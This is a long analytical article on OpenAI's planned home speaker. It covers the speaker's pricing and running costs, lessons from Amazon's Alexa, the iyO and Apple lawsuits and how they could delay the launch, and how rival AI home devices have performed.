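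Either price would be high for a smart speaker. Amazon was selling its large Echo Studio for $219 in August, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI’s donut with cameras, speakers, and ChatGPT said to be portable* (2026). Apple launched its second full-size HomePod at $299 in 2023 and the much smaller HomePod mini at $99 in 2020. Jitesh Ubrani, who tracks device sales at the market research firm IDC, told Engadget in July that the best-selling speakers have cost under $100 and that many people "would balk at the idea of spending $300" (*Smart speakers could help OpenAI lose even more money*). The higher figure had not yet come out.

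Buyers may also have to pay every month. Amazon announced that Alexa+, the generative AI version of its assistant, would be included in Prime membership and cost everyone else $19.99 a month. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that Google charges for Gemini Live, the free-flowing conversation mode on its Home speaker. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI's speaker will need a ChatGPT subscription. At $20 a month, a subscription would cost $720 over three years, more than the difference between a $250 device and a $350 one.

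### What OpenAI would keep from each sale

The simplest way to earn money from a speaker is the unit margin, which is the price of one device minus the cost of making and selling it. The cost of OpenAI's speaker is unknown, but if it is $200, including parts, assembly, shipping, returns and the shop's share, the margin is $50 at a price of $250 and $150 at $350. Raising the price by 40% triples the margin, which may be reason enough for OpenAI to consider a higher price.

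The profit depends heavily on the assumed cost. If the metal body, camera and motors raised that cost to $240, the $250 speaker would earn $10 and the $350 one would earn $110. It's quite possible that OpenAI found it could not build the design it wanted within the February price range.

OpenAI agreed to pay $6.5 billion for io. To recover that sum, it would have to sell 130 million speakers at a profit of $50 each, or about 43 million at $150 each. The whole industry shipped a little over 100 million smart speakers and displays in 2022, by IDC's count, and the yearly declines that Ubrani gave Engadget imply that 2026 shipments will be almost 40% lower. At that rate, 130 million speakers would equal about two years of industry shipments, and 43 million would equal about two-thirds of a year's.

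This test is too harsh, because OpenAI has already bought io, reportedly with shares, and cancelling the speaker wouldn't undo the purchase. It also acquired a team that is working on several products. A fairer test is whether speaker sales could pay for that team from now on. If each of its 400 or so members costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the team costs $200 million a year. OpenAI would need to sell 4 million speakers a year at $250 to cover that, or 1.3 million at $350. Those numbers are plausible for a successful product, but they assume each speaker costs OpenAI nothing after the sale.

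### What each conversation would cost

OpenAI would keep paying to run each speaker after selling it, because the device would use the company's servers every time its owner talked to it. An old-fashioned loudspeaker costs its maker almost nothing after the sale.

OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1, which is a starting point for estimating what the speaker would cost to run. Developers pay separately for the stronger model that handles hard questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*.

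Sessions are billed for as long as they are open, including when both sides are silent or the stronger model is working. Suppose an owner makes 20 requests a day, each with 15 seconds of conversation, and the speaker keeps the session open for another 15 seconds each time in case there is a follow-up. That comes to ten minutes a day, half of it silence, and costs $183 a year at list price.

OpenAI's own cost is lower, and can be roughly estimated from its finances. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* cites a gross margin of 39% for the first quarter of 2026, so OpenAI spent about 61 cents on directly providing its services for every dollar of revenue. If voice has the same margin as the rest of the business, a minute costs OpenAI about 3 cents, and ten minutes a day costs $111 a year. The margin on voice may well be different, so this estimate shows only the scale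 of the problem.

| Price of the speaker | Unit margin, if it costs $200 to make and sell | Sales needed to recover $6.5 billion | Time until voice costs use up the margin, at ten minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $50 | 130 million | 5 months |
| $300 | $100 | 65 million | 11 months |
| $350 | $150 | 43 million | 16 months |
| $400 | $200 | 33 million | 22 months |

People keep speakers for years. Ubrani told Engadget that most Americans aren't replacing theirs, because new features arrive through the cloud and the old hardware still works. If an owner bought OpenAI's speaker for $350, used it for five years and paid nothing else, OpenAI would lose money on that owner for more than three of those years, assuming costs stayed the same.

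The cost of a minute probably won't stay the same. If it halved every year, three years of use would cost about $195 instead of $334. That is still more than the margin on a $350 speaker, though slightly less than the margin on a $400 one. Some of the conversations would have taken place on the owner's phone anyway, so OpenAI should count only the cost of the extra ones against the speaker.

The estimate leaves out both the stronger model and the camera. The developer version of GPT-Live-1 does not accept images, so the nearest published price is for gpt-realtime-2.1, another OpenAI voice model. Its image input costs $5 per million tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input. If one picture takes up 1,000 tokens, it costs half a cent. Sending one with each of 20 daily requests would add about $37 a year at list price, and sending one every minute for 16 hours a day would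 add about $1,750. The mini version costs $0.80 per million tokens, which would reduce the second figure to about $280. OpenAI could therefore probably afford to process a picture whenever the owner asks something, but continually sending pictures to a large model would cost far more than the device.

Frequent conversation would also be expensive. On the same assumptions, someone who talked to the speaker for three hours a day, the current limit for Plus subscribers, would cost OpenAI about $2,000 a year. Under a flat monthly fee, OpenAI would lose the most money on the people most attached to the device.

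### Subscriptions, shopping and advertising

A subscription is the most obvious way to cover these costs. If someone subscribes because of the speaker at $20 a month, the price at which OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023, OpenAI would receive $240 a year. That would cover about 22 minutes of voice a day at 3 cents a minute, not counting the cost of the stronger model and the camera.

It is hard to tell which subscriptions to attribute to the speaker. Many of the first buyers will probably already pay for ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have collected their fees anyway. If only one buyer in five is a new subscriber, the speaker adds an average of $48 a year in subscription revenue per unit, less than half of the $111 that ten minutes of use a day would cost. Fees from existing subscribers also count if the speaker keeps them from leaving for a rival, but OpenAI would struggle to measure that even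 with its own data.

The February report's mention of purchases by facial recognition suggests that OpenAI was considering a commission on shopping. At an assumed commission of 3%, an owner would have to spend about $3,700 a year through the speaker to cover $111 of voice costs. Few people are likely to spend that much through a device that can't show them what they are buying, though they might use it to reorder products they already know, such as detergent or coffee.

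OpenAI also earns money from adverts, which it began showing in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort", as Landymore (2026) recalled in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. By August the adverts were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. Even if only 100 million people saw them, that would be $10 a year per person, enough to cover about a month of the speaker's voice costs. None of the reports mentions adverts on the speaker. Spoken adverts would be much more annoying than written ones, because listeners can't glance past them, and they would seem out of place on a device that Altman has promised will feel peaceful.

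### What happened to Amazon

Amazon tried most of this first, with its Alexa assistant and Echo speakers. It sold most of the speakers at cost and expected to make money when people used them, mainly for voice shopping.

People mostly asked Alexa for music and the weather. It handled about a billion interactions a week in 2018, according to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?*, and lost almost $5 billion that year. That is a loss of nearly 10 cents per interaction, though salaries and hardware presumably account for much of it. Amazon let customers order Domino's pizza and Uber rides by voice, but few did.

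Later reports gave larger losses. TechRadar's *People are using their Alexa speakers as glorified timers* cites The Wall Street Journal's finding that Amazon's device business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. According to Engadget, Business Insider reported that the unit containing Alexa had a $3 billion operating loss in the first quarter of 2022 and attributed the "vast majority" of it to the assistant. The two figures cover different parts of Amazon, so they can't be added together. Neither is the exact cost of Alexa, because the device business sold more than speakers and the 2022 unit also included Prime Video.

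They are still a serious warning for OpenAI, especially about shopping. Amazon owns the store, so it had far more to gain from a voice order than a company that would collect only a commission. It also had its customers' payment details, addresses and order histories, but it still could not get people to buy much by voice.

Amazon's main response was Alexa+, which it announced in 2025. It was the first version of the assistant with a monthly fee, though Prime members get it at no extra charge. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that it runs on a mix of Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's models, and that "problems persist." Her article was about reported talks between Amazon and OpenAI over Alexa, which raised the possibility that OpenAI could earn money from a competing speaker without building one.

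It is unclear whether Alexa+ has fixed Amazon's finances. Ubrani told Engadget that the smarter assistants had done little to change the market's direction. Shipments fell 6.7% in 2025 after falling 11.8% in 2024, but IDC expected them to fall 9.6% in 2026. Heavy use of Alexa+ by Prime members could even increase the losses, because a generative model costs more to run than the older Alexa software.

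OpenAI does have one advantage over the Amazon of 2018, because many people already pay for ChatGPT and the speaker would give them another way to use it. Amazon had to find a reason for people to pay for Alexa after giving it away for a decade.

### Would it deepen OpenAI's losses?

Engadget argued in July that OpenAI would be entering a shrinking market with an expensive product, in a business where the leading company has failed to make money. It also cited Fidji Simo, who warned staff in spring 2026 that OpenAI was "distracted by side quests", meaning costly software projects such as the video generator Sora. Engadget argued that a talking speaker looks like another side quest.

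OpenAI is already losing a lot of money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports figures that OpenAI gave investors in November. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while the adjusted operating loss, which excludes certain expenses, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Because revenue grew faster than the loss, the adjusted margin improved from -150% to -109%, but OpenAI was still spending more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

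An ordinary launch would change losses of this size very little. Suppose OpenAI sold 5 million speakers in a year at $250, and every owner used ten minutes of voice a day for a full year without paying for a subscription. The sales would bring in $250 million after costs, but the conversations would then cost about $560 million, leaving a net loss of roughly $310 million. In the third quarter, OpenAI lost that much in less than three days on average. At $350 a unit, OpenAI would make about $190 million in the first year, then lose money once sales stopped and owners kept talking to their speakers.

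It would be riskier for OpenAI if the speaker sold very well without subscriptions. With 100 million speakers in use, the number Altman gave his staff as a sales goal, voice alone would cost about $11 billion a year if each were used for ten minutes a day. OpenAI would have to charge for voice, limit it or make it much cheaper to provide long before then, but most owners would have bought the speaker expecting to talk to it freely.

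So Engadget is probably right that a speaker would lose money at first, but OpenAI can afford the loss. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in 2026, according to The Decoder. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that by November the company was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock market listing until 2027. The objection that a speaker would distract OpenAI is stronger. Landymore reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said most of its revenue now comes from businesses, and a kitchen speaker has no obvious benefit for them. The speaker would also arrive around the time OpenAI hopes to list its shares, when investors will be asking which of its projects make money.

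### What control of a device is worth

The best argument for accepting these losses is that the speaker would make OpenAI less dependent on Apple and Google. *Hardware Shift*, Pease's blog post for the analyst firm Aragon Research, applies this familiar argument to the speaker. Apple and Google decide which assistant a phone's button opens, what an app may do in the background and whether it may read messages. Apple has also traditionally taken up to 30% of the price of subscriptions bought in iPhone apps, or up to $6 of a $20 monthly fee.

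Recent events make this dependence look riskier. Goldman mentioned Apple's deal with Google to power Siri, which puts a rival's models behind the assistant built into every iPhone. Even if OpenAI improves ChatGPT, it can't make Apple choose it as the default.

Ubrani, although sceptical about the market, gave Engadget a second argument for hardware. He thinks an assistant has to understand its user's surroundings to be truly helpful, and that OpenAI needs its own device for this. He also thinks a speaker is the easiest device to start with, because phones and glasses have more complicated supply chains and phones need certification from mobile networks. If he is right, OpenAI might reasonably accept early losses on the speaker while it learns to make hardware.

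That argument is sound, but it supports a modest first product better than one OpenAI hopes to sell by the tens of millions. The speaker would also only partly free OpenAI from the phone companies. Its owner will probably set it up with a phone app, as with most smart speakers, and will still leave the house with an iPhone or an Android phone. Avoiding Apple's share of subscription fees is weak support too, since people can already do that by paying on OpenAI's website.

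The benefit is therefore limited to what people do at home by voice. It could still matter if the speaker makes ChatGPT the assistant people turn to first, and if the information it gathers about them makes them reluctant to switch. An OpenAI phone would do far more to weaken Apple's and Google's hold, which may be why the company is reportedly working on one, but it would cost much more to develop and lose more money if it failed.

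## When is the speaker due, and could the lawsuits delay it?

OpenAI has told a federal court that its first device will not ship before the end of February 2027, and it has not given a firmer date since. As of 6 December 2026, it had not shown the speaker in public, and no outlet seems to have reported a postponement. iyO and Apple are both suing OpenAI over its hardware. iyO has won an order that stops OpenAI from using a name, and Apple's case could force design changes, but neither company has stopped OpenAI from making or selling the speaker.

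### The dates

OpenAI could show the speaker months before anyone can buy it, as Apple did with the first iPhone, which it unveiled in January 2007 and began selling that June. Steve Jobs explained that the phone needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission, whose public records would have revealed it. A speaker with Wi-Fi also needs approval, so OpenAI may have the same reason to unveil it early.

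| When | Who gave the date | Unveiling | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Altman and Ive, to OpenAI's staff | – | Late 2026 |
| June 2025 | Tang Tan, in a court declaration | – | At least a year away |
| November 2025 | Altman and Ive, on stage | – | In less than two years |
| January 2026 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs | Second half of 2026 | – |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, in a court filing | – | Not before the end of February 2027 |
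| July and August 2026 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | 2026 | 2027 |

Lehane made his remark to Axios at Davos, and it concerned only an unveiling. Three weeks later, on 9 February, OpenAI told the court hearing iyO's case that nothing would ship before the end of February 2027. (It must have meant hardware from the io team, since it began shipping the Codex Micro keypad in July 2026.)

The filing is the best evidence of when sales will start. OpenAI had a reason to name a late date, because it was trying to persuade the judge that a hearing could wait. But misleading a federal judge is a serious matter, and Bloomberg's sources later gave 2027 as well. The filing sets only an earliest date, so OpenAI could start selling the speaker in March or December 2027 without contradicting it.

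OpenAI's executives have been vaguer in public. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Not just one* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Joanna Stern in July that devices were "coming soon" but gave no date. According to the Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*, Bloomberg's August article pointed to a possible launch in 2027.

If OpenAI has not shown the speaker by 31 December, Lehane and Bloomberg's sources will both have been wrong about when it would be unveiled. That alone would be weak evidence that sales will be delayed. Apple announced its second full-size HomePod in January 2023 and started selling it about two weeks later, so OpenAI could unveil the speaker in February and still start selling it in March.

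The largest known delay, from late 2026 to 2027, had happened by February 2026. Apple's lawsuit can't have caused it, because Apple didn't sue until July. iyO had already sued by February, but its case was still only about a name.

### iyO and the name "io"

iyO plans to sell the iyO One, a $999 device that sits in the ear and lets its wearer talk to AI software. It sued io, OpenAI, Altman and Ive on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after Altman and Ive had announced their merger. Its main claim was trademark infringement. A registered trademark gives its owner the exclusive right to use a name for certain goods, and another company infringes it by using a name that is likely to confuse buyers.

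iyO relied on a version of this called reverse confusion. Usually a small newcomer copies a famous brand. Here the newcomer was the famous one, so people who came across an iyO earpiece might assume that OpenAI made it. iyO would then lose control of its own reputation even if nobody ever bought the wrong product.

Judge Trina Thompson granted a temporary restraining order on 20 June 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld it that December. Such orders are meant to keep the situation unchanged for a short time, until a judge can consider the matter fully, but this one lasted ten months.

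In a declaration OpenAI submitted in its defence, Tan stated that the device was neither in-ear nor wearable and was at least a year from sale. He was trying to show that OpenAI would not compete with an earpiece. His statement provided some of the few firm public facts about the device, and it fits the speaker that reporters later described.

OpenAI then tried to end the dispute by giving up the name. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, declared in February 2026 that the company had reviewed its product names after buying io and had decided not to use "io" for any AI hardware. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026), OpenAI offered to leave the restraining order in place and asked to move the April hearing to January 2027. iyO refused, arguing that OpenAI had given no real assurance that it would not return to the name,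 and that the uncertainty was driving away investors and using up iyO's money.

On 23 April 2026, Thompson granted iyO a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends or the judge changes it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). OpenAI had argued that there was nothing left to forbid. Under American law, however, a defendant who stops doing something after being sued must make it "absolutely clear" that it won't start again, and Thompson found that Welinder's declaration did not meet that standard.

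Eight trademark applications that iyO discovered counted against OpenAI. An entity called Weynorth Limited had filed them for names close to "iyO" and "io", covering goods that included computer hardware. When iyO asked about Weynorth, OpenAI and the other defendants objected and did not say whether they were connected to it. At the April hearing, they said the applications had been dead for four days, but Thompson refused to consider this because they had raised it too late.

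She found that six of the eight factors courts in the western United States use to judge trademark confusion favored iyO, some only slightly, and that two were neutral. The names differ by one letter and sound the same, and both companies had described their products as replacements for traditional computers. OpenAI's strongest factor was how carefully customers shop, because someone who pays $999, books an ear cleaning and goes to a custom fitting is unlikely to buy the wrong brand by accident.

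iyO's survey evidence was weaker than its headline number. Its expert found that 62.3% of respondents were confused, but the figure fell to 24% after he subtracted the result from a control group. So about 38% of the control group had seemed confused as well. OpenAI also objected that the survey had left out its name and logo, and that more than a third of respondents had household incomes under $50,000. Thompson gave the survey a little weight and put off deciding how accurate it was.

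The order still allows OpenAI to develop, show and sell the speaker under another name. Thompson granted iyO's motion without listing what OpenAI may not do, but MacTech (2026) described the effect as a ban on using the name "io" for hardware while the lawsuit continues. That fits her reasoning, which is entirely about branding. OpenAI told the court that it had already adopted another name, but it has not made that name public.

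iyO's newer claims could matter more. On 13 March 2026 it accused the defendants of stealing trade secrets as well, and added Tan to the case. A judge who agreed could restrict technology, which is much harder to replace than a name. OpenAI asked the court to strike or dismiss the new complaint, and Thompson scheduled that argument for 28 July. If the claims survived, iyO would still have to show that something in a tabletop speaker came from an earpiece. The likeliest overlap is in how a device picks out a voice from background noise, but that is a guess. The next conference in the case is due on 17 December 2026.

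### What Apple alleges

Apple's lawsuit is the more serious threat because it concerns how OpenAI developed its hardware. On 10 July 2026, Apple (2026) sued OpenAI, io, Tan and Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer. The case, *Apple v. Liu*, No. 5:26-cv-07078, is before Judge Edward Davila in the same federal district as iyO's lawsuit.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Suppose a company spends two years learning how fast to polish an alloy to get a particular matt finish. A rival may lawfully find the same speed through its own experiments, or by buying the product and studying it. But if an engineer copies the company's instructions before leaving and the rival uses them, both may be liable. The engineer's general skill at finishing metal isn't a trade secret, so the engineer can use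 it in the next job.

Apple brought two claims for breach of contract and four under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal trade-secret law, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Apple's allegations against Tan centre on recruitment. It claims that he used Apple's internal project names when interviewing its employees, and that candidates were told to bring "actual parts", prototypes and design material to "show and tell" sessions. The parts allegedly included batteries and main logic boards.

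Apple accuses Liu of keeping and opening its files after he left in January 2026, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages. Apple also alleges that the two men coached new recruits on avoiding scrutiny when leaving.

Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that the complaint could become "a very big case". He said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California, where the law lets people leave for a competitor, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them. Apple's figure of more than 400 former employees therefore does little to prove theft.

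### OpenAI's answer

On 3 August, OpenAI published a reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), with text messages and emails attached. The company argued that Liu had opened Apple's information because Apple employees kept asking him for help.

The messages partly support this. The day after Liu's last day at Apple, a colleague was still copying his work files so Apple could keep them. A few days later, a former colleague asked him to recall a decision about a product, and he answered. In March, he told former colleagues which shared folder to look in and whom to ask. One person on that thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

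These messages are awkward for Apple because they show its staff asking a competitor's employee for help. But they also show Apple files in an iCloud account that Liu still used after leaving, which is close to what Apple complained about. OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and none concern what Tan asked candidates to bring to interviews. On that, OpenAI wrote only that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

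The emails concern whether Apple gave OpenAI any warning. In February, Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, then thanked him in a second email for a phone call that had never happened. Gross had spoken to a former Apple employee named Wang and confused the two men. OpenAI emphasizes this mistake, but Gross wrote the next day that only the second email had gone to the wrong person. The first email's subject line was about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. So Chang knew in February that Apple had a complaint of this kind, though apparently not the specific accusations. OpenAI says Apple did not follow up for five months.

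On 6 August OpenAI asked Davila to dismiss the case. 9to5Mac listed its three main arguments: Apple had not shown that it owned a protectable secret, plausibly described any misuse, or plausibly shown any harm. Apple replied on 19 August that it could hardly describe its secrets in detail in a public document. MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple also pointed to OpenAI's description of an innocent explanation for Tan's conduct as "at least equally plausible". At this stage a judge decides only whether the accusations are plausible, assuming the facts are as the complaint describes them. Apple argued that the case should therefore go forward when two plausible explanations compete.

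OpenAI answered on 31 August that Apple had failed to protect itself and was blaming others for "its own sloppy procedures", according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). Information loses its legal protection if its owner didn't make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, so Apple's case would be weaker if it had left former employees with access to its files.

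In June 2026 another judge in the district, Rita Lin, dismissed a similar lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk's company xAI for the second time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported her reasoning that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. Apple's complaint is harder to dismiss on that ground because it alleges that a candidate was asked to bring in a logic board, which would go well beyond asking about past work.

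Davila was due to hear the motion to dismiss on 1 October, and no outlet seems to have reported a ruling by early December. But OpenAI filed claims against Apple on 27 November, which suggests that Davila had let at least part of Apple's case continue. A defendant usually files such claims with its answer to the complaint, and if it has asked for dismissal, it doesn't normally have to answer until the judge has decided. OpenAI may also have chosen not to wait for the ruling. Either way, the case was proceeding, because Davila had already ordered OpenAI to hand over evidence.

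### The injunction Apple asked for

After suing, Apple offered to hold off on seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply before a trial, if OpenAI accepted five conditions. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI agreed to stop accessing Apple's confidential information, to halt any ongoing use of it and to preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on the other two conditions, that forensic experts inspect devices and accounts and that OpenAI's own systems be searched. By early August, Apple had asked the court for an injunction.

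The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether to let a competitor's experts check OpenAI engineers' computers. Promising not to use secrets it denied having carried little risk for OpenAI, but allowing that inspection a few months before its first big hardware launch was much riskier.

On 13 October, Davila granted part of Apple's request. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to hand over, within two weeks, the copies its side had already made of devices, along with the guides and scripts it used to interview Apple candidates. Apple could also question Tan, Liu and a third person, Alyssa Peng, under oath. Apple's expert had concluded that Liu used one of its secret files in March 2026, and that in June he told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored". The defendants replied that Apple did not claim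 either of them had deleted or restored anything. Davila declined to choose between the experts, but he agreed that logs and similar traces might disappear.

Davila refused one of Apple's requests, which was for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. The speaker reportedly has a metal body and a rechargeable battery, so Apple was apparently interested in parts such a device would need, though that doesn't show that OpenAI copied anything. Davila thought such broad requests should wait for the ordinary exchange of evidence, and wrote that the worry about Apple rummaging through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous".

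The next day, at a hearing in San Jose, he said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets and to have experts copy 14 employees' devices that might hold Apple's data, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's account. Apple's lawyer told Davila that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples", not 400.

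Davila's order of 16 October (docket entry 188) approved a forensic inspection and declared the injunction request moot because the agreement had given Apple most of what it wanted. He did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything. Apple now says OpenAI is under orders to stop using Apple's confidential information, as Inquisitr reported. That is fair in that Davila can enforce the agreement, but people could easily mistake it for a finding that OpenAI had been using the information.

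*OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) called the agreement Apple's second win in a row. Apple got a third two weeks later, when a judge required OpenAI to give up more details about its recruitment and its employees' devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (28 October 2026).

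### OpenAI's claims against Apple

Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI made an accusation much like Apple's. It told the court that an engineer had come from Apple, stayed for about six months and gone back. It said the engineer sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, including pictures of unreleased hardware, manufacturing data and supplier details, and then presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported that OpenAI asked for time to investigate. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for the claim.

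The timing was convenient for OpenAI, which was about to lose an argument. But the number of files and the kinds of material are specific enough to check, and OpenAI should be able to tell from its logs whether the files left its systems. It will be harder to prove what happened at Apple afterwards.

OpenAI turned the accusation into counterclaims on 27 November. It also argued that Apple's employment practices "trap" people who leave, because Apple can accuse almost any of them of taking something. Some of the messages OpenAI had published illustrate how a departing engineer may be in breach without having done anything, if Apple's systems leave files in the engineer's account. Apple denies the counterclaims.

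In its counterclaims, OpenAI also accuses Apple of discouraging hardware companies from working on OpenAI's devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Business Quarter's *OpenAI countersues Apple over trade secrets* (2026) described this as alleged interference with supplier relationships. If OpenAI is right, the dispute may already be affecting its hardware plans, though nobody has reported that a supplier stopped working on the speaker.

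### How a delay could come about

A court seems unlikely to block the speaker itself before a spring launch. iyO's injunction covers a name that OpenAI says it has dropped, and Apple has accepted an agreement that covers only information. To block the speaker, Apple would have to show that a particular trade secret was used in it. Even then, federal law lets a judge, in exceptional cases, allow a defendant to keep using a secret and pay a royalty. A trial probably won't start until well after the first speakers are due.

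The closest precedent also suggests that work on the speaker could continue. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company, sued Uber in the same district and accused an engineer of leaving with about 14,000 files. The judge barred that engineer from working on Uber's laser sensors and ordered Uber to return the files, but he let the self-driving programme continue. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. A similar order against Tan would hurt OpenAI, since he runs its hardware engineering, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a product whose design was reportedly final by July.

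OpenAI is more likely to lose time to a redesign. It has promised not to use the disputed information, and experts are to copy the devices of 14 employees. If, for example, the experts found in January that the finish on the speaker's metal body came from an Apple document, OpenAI would need engineers who had never seen the document to redo the finish. A supplier would then have to make new samples, and OpenAI would have to test them for wear. If that took three months, a launch planned for March would move to June. Replacing a few lines of battery-charging code might take only weeks.

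A company that wants to sell a new device in March generally has to start building stock around the turn of the year, so a problem that would have been cheap to fix last summer could now leave OpenAI with finished speakers it can't sell. OpenAI's lawyers know this and may already have had engineers replace anything legally doubtful, though nobody has reported that they have.

Suppliers could delay the speaker even if no court finds that OpenAI stole anything. Luxshare and Goertek, the Chinese manufacturers that OpenAI approached in 2025, both make products for Apple. A factory manager who depends on Apple for much of the plant's income would see the risk in helping a company that Apple is suing, even without a threat. Sharing suppliers also carries a legal risk. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler has warned companies against doing it without strict controls, because one customer's secrets can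 leak into another's product. Keeping separate engineers for each customer takes time and money, and may prevent OpenAI from using the people who know the process best.

The evidence that this has happened is weak. OpenAI is an interested party, and Apple hasn't had to answer the accusation in court. Pressure from Apple could explain why Luxshare reportedly did not take on assembling OpenAI's phone, but the source of that report suggested a more ordinary reason.

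Hiring is the least likely of these to delay the speaker. Apple can't forbid its engineers to leave, because California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements and federal trade-secret law does not let a judge block someone's new job merely because of what that person knows. Still, CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reported OpenAI's view that Apple sets departing employees up for accusations. An Apple engineer who has watched colleagues face questioning under oath may decide to stay. OpenAI also has to be far more careful in interviews. Neither company has published figures showing that departures have slowed since July.

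A drop in hiring now would mostly affect the glasses and the phone, because engineers who join in early 2027 will arrive too late to do much for a speaker that is about to enter production. The more immediate problem is that the lawsuits take up the time of people already at OpenAI. Tan is a defendant in both, and he will have to work with his lawyers during the same months he is working with the factories.

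Ordinary engineering problems are at least as likely as the lawsuits to delay the speaker, because OpenAI has never brought a device this complex to market. If the speaker is delayed again, OpenAI may find it convenient to blame Apple. There would be good evidence that the lawsuits caused the delay only if it came with a court order, a changed part or a lost supplier.

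## How have comparable AI devices worked and sold?

The closest products to OpenAI's speaker are the home devices that Amazon, Google and Apple now sell with assistants built on large language models. Reviewers mostly like the hardware but complain of slow answers and failed requests. Companies that tried to invent a new kind of AI device have generally done much worse. Meta's camera glasses are the big exception.

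### Amazon's Alexa+

Amazon had distributed about 600 million Alexa devices by early 2025, and it has spread Alexa+ largely by including it in Prime. Members can use it on Echo speakers and displays, tablets, an app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Alexa+ launched in Japan on 29 October 2026, free at first and later 3,000 yen a month for people without Prime (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

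Amazon doesn't seem to have published how many people use Alexa+ on a speaker. Constantin (2026) explains in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that the circulating figure of more than 400 million users counts people who used Amazon's shopping assistant over a year. The best evidence about use comes from televisions. Rijo (2026) reported in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that every Fire TV device in the US now has the new assistant and that people hold nearly twice as many conversations with it. These people didn't choose Alexa+, so the increase doesn't come only from enthusiasts signing up. But asking for a film aloud is easier than typing its name with a remote control, and Alexa+ has no such obvious advantage on a speaker.

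The Japanese article *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) transcribes a press event in Japan where Amazon's staff gave figures on how customers there use the older Alexa. Customers had almost 30 billion exchanges with it over three years. In the past year, they used it for more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions and 520 million hours of music. If the exchanges were spread evenly over the three years, roughly a quarter of the past year's were smart-home actions, such as switching on lights or air conditioners. The staff also mentioned alarms, weather forecasts, films and family calls. Most of these uses require an assistant to be fast and consistently correct, but very few require much intelligence.

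Alexa+ has sometimes been worse at these jobs. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, wrote in December 2025 that it could no longer reliably start her coffee machine and gave a different excuse nearly every time. The likely reason is that Alexa+ uses a language model, which composes a new command for each request. The old Alexa matched each request to one of a fixed list of commands and filled in details such as which lamp and how bright, so the same words always produced the same result, and unfamiliar words produced an apology. The language model can understand "it's too gloomy in here", which the old system couldn't, but it may get "start the coffee" right one day and wrong the next.

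Amazon has had a year to work on Alexa+, and reviewers now compare other home assistants unfavorably with it. Some of their remaining complaints aren't about AI. Snell (2026), in *HomeView review*, found Amazon's kitchen display slow and returned it because he was tired of its marketing messages.

### Google's Home Speaker

Google released its Home Speaker, designed around its Gemini language models, in June 2026. It costs about $100 and has no camera. Early reviews were mixed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Critics liked the more natural conversation, especially in the paid Gemini Live mode, but said the speaker didn't respond to some questions and got confused.

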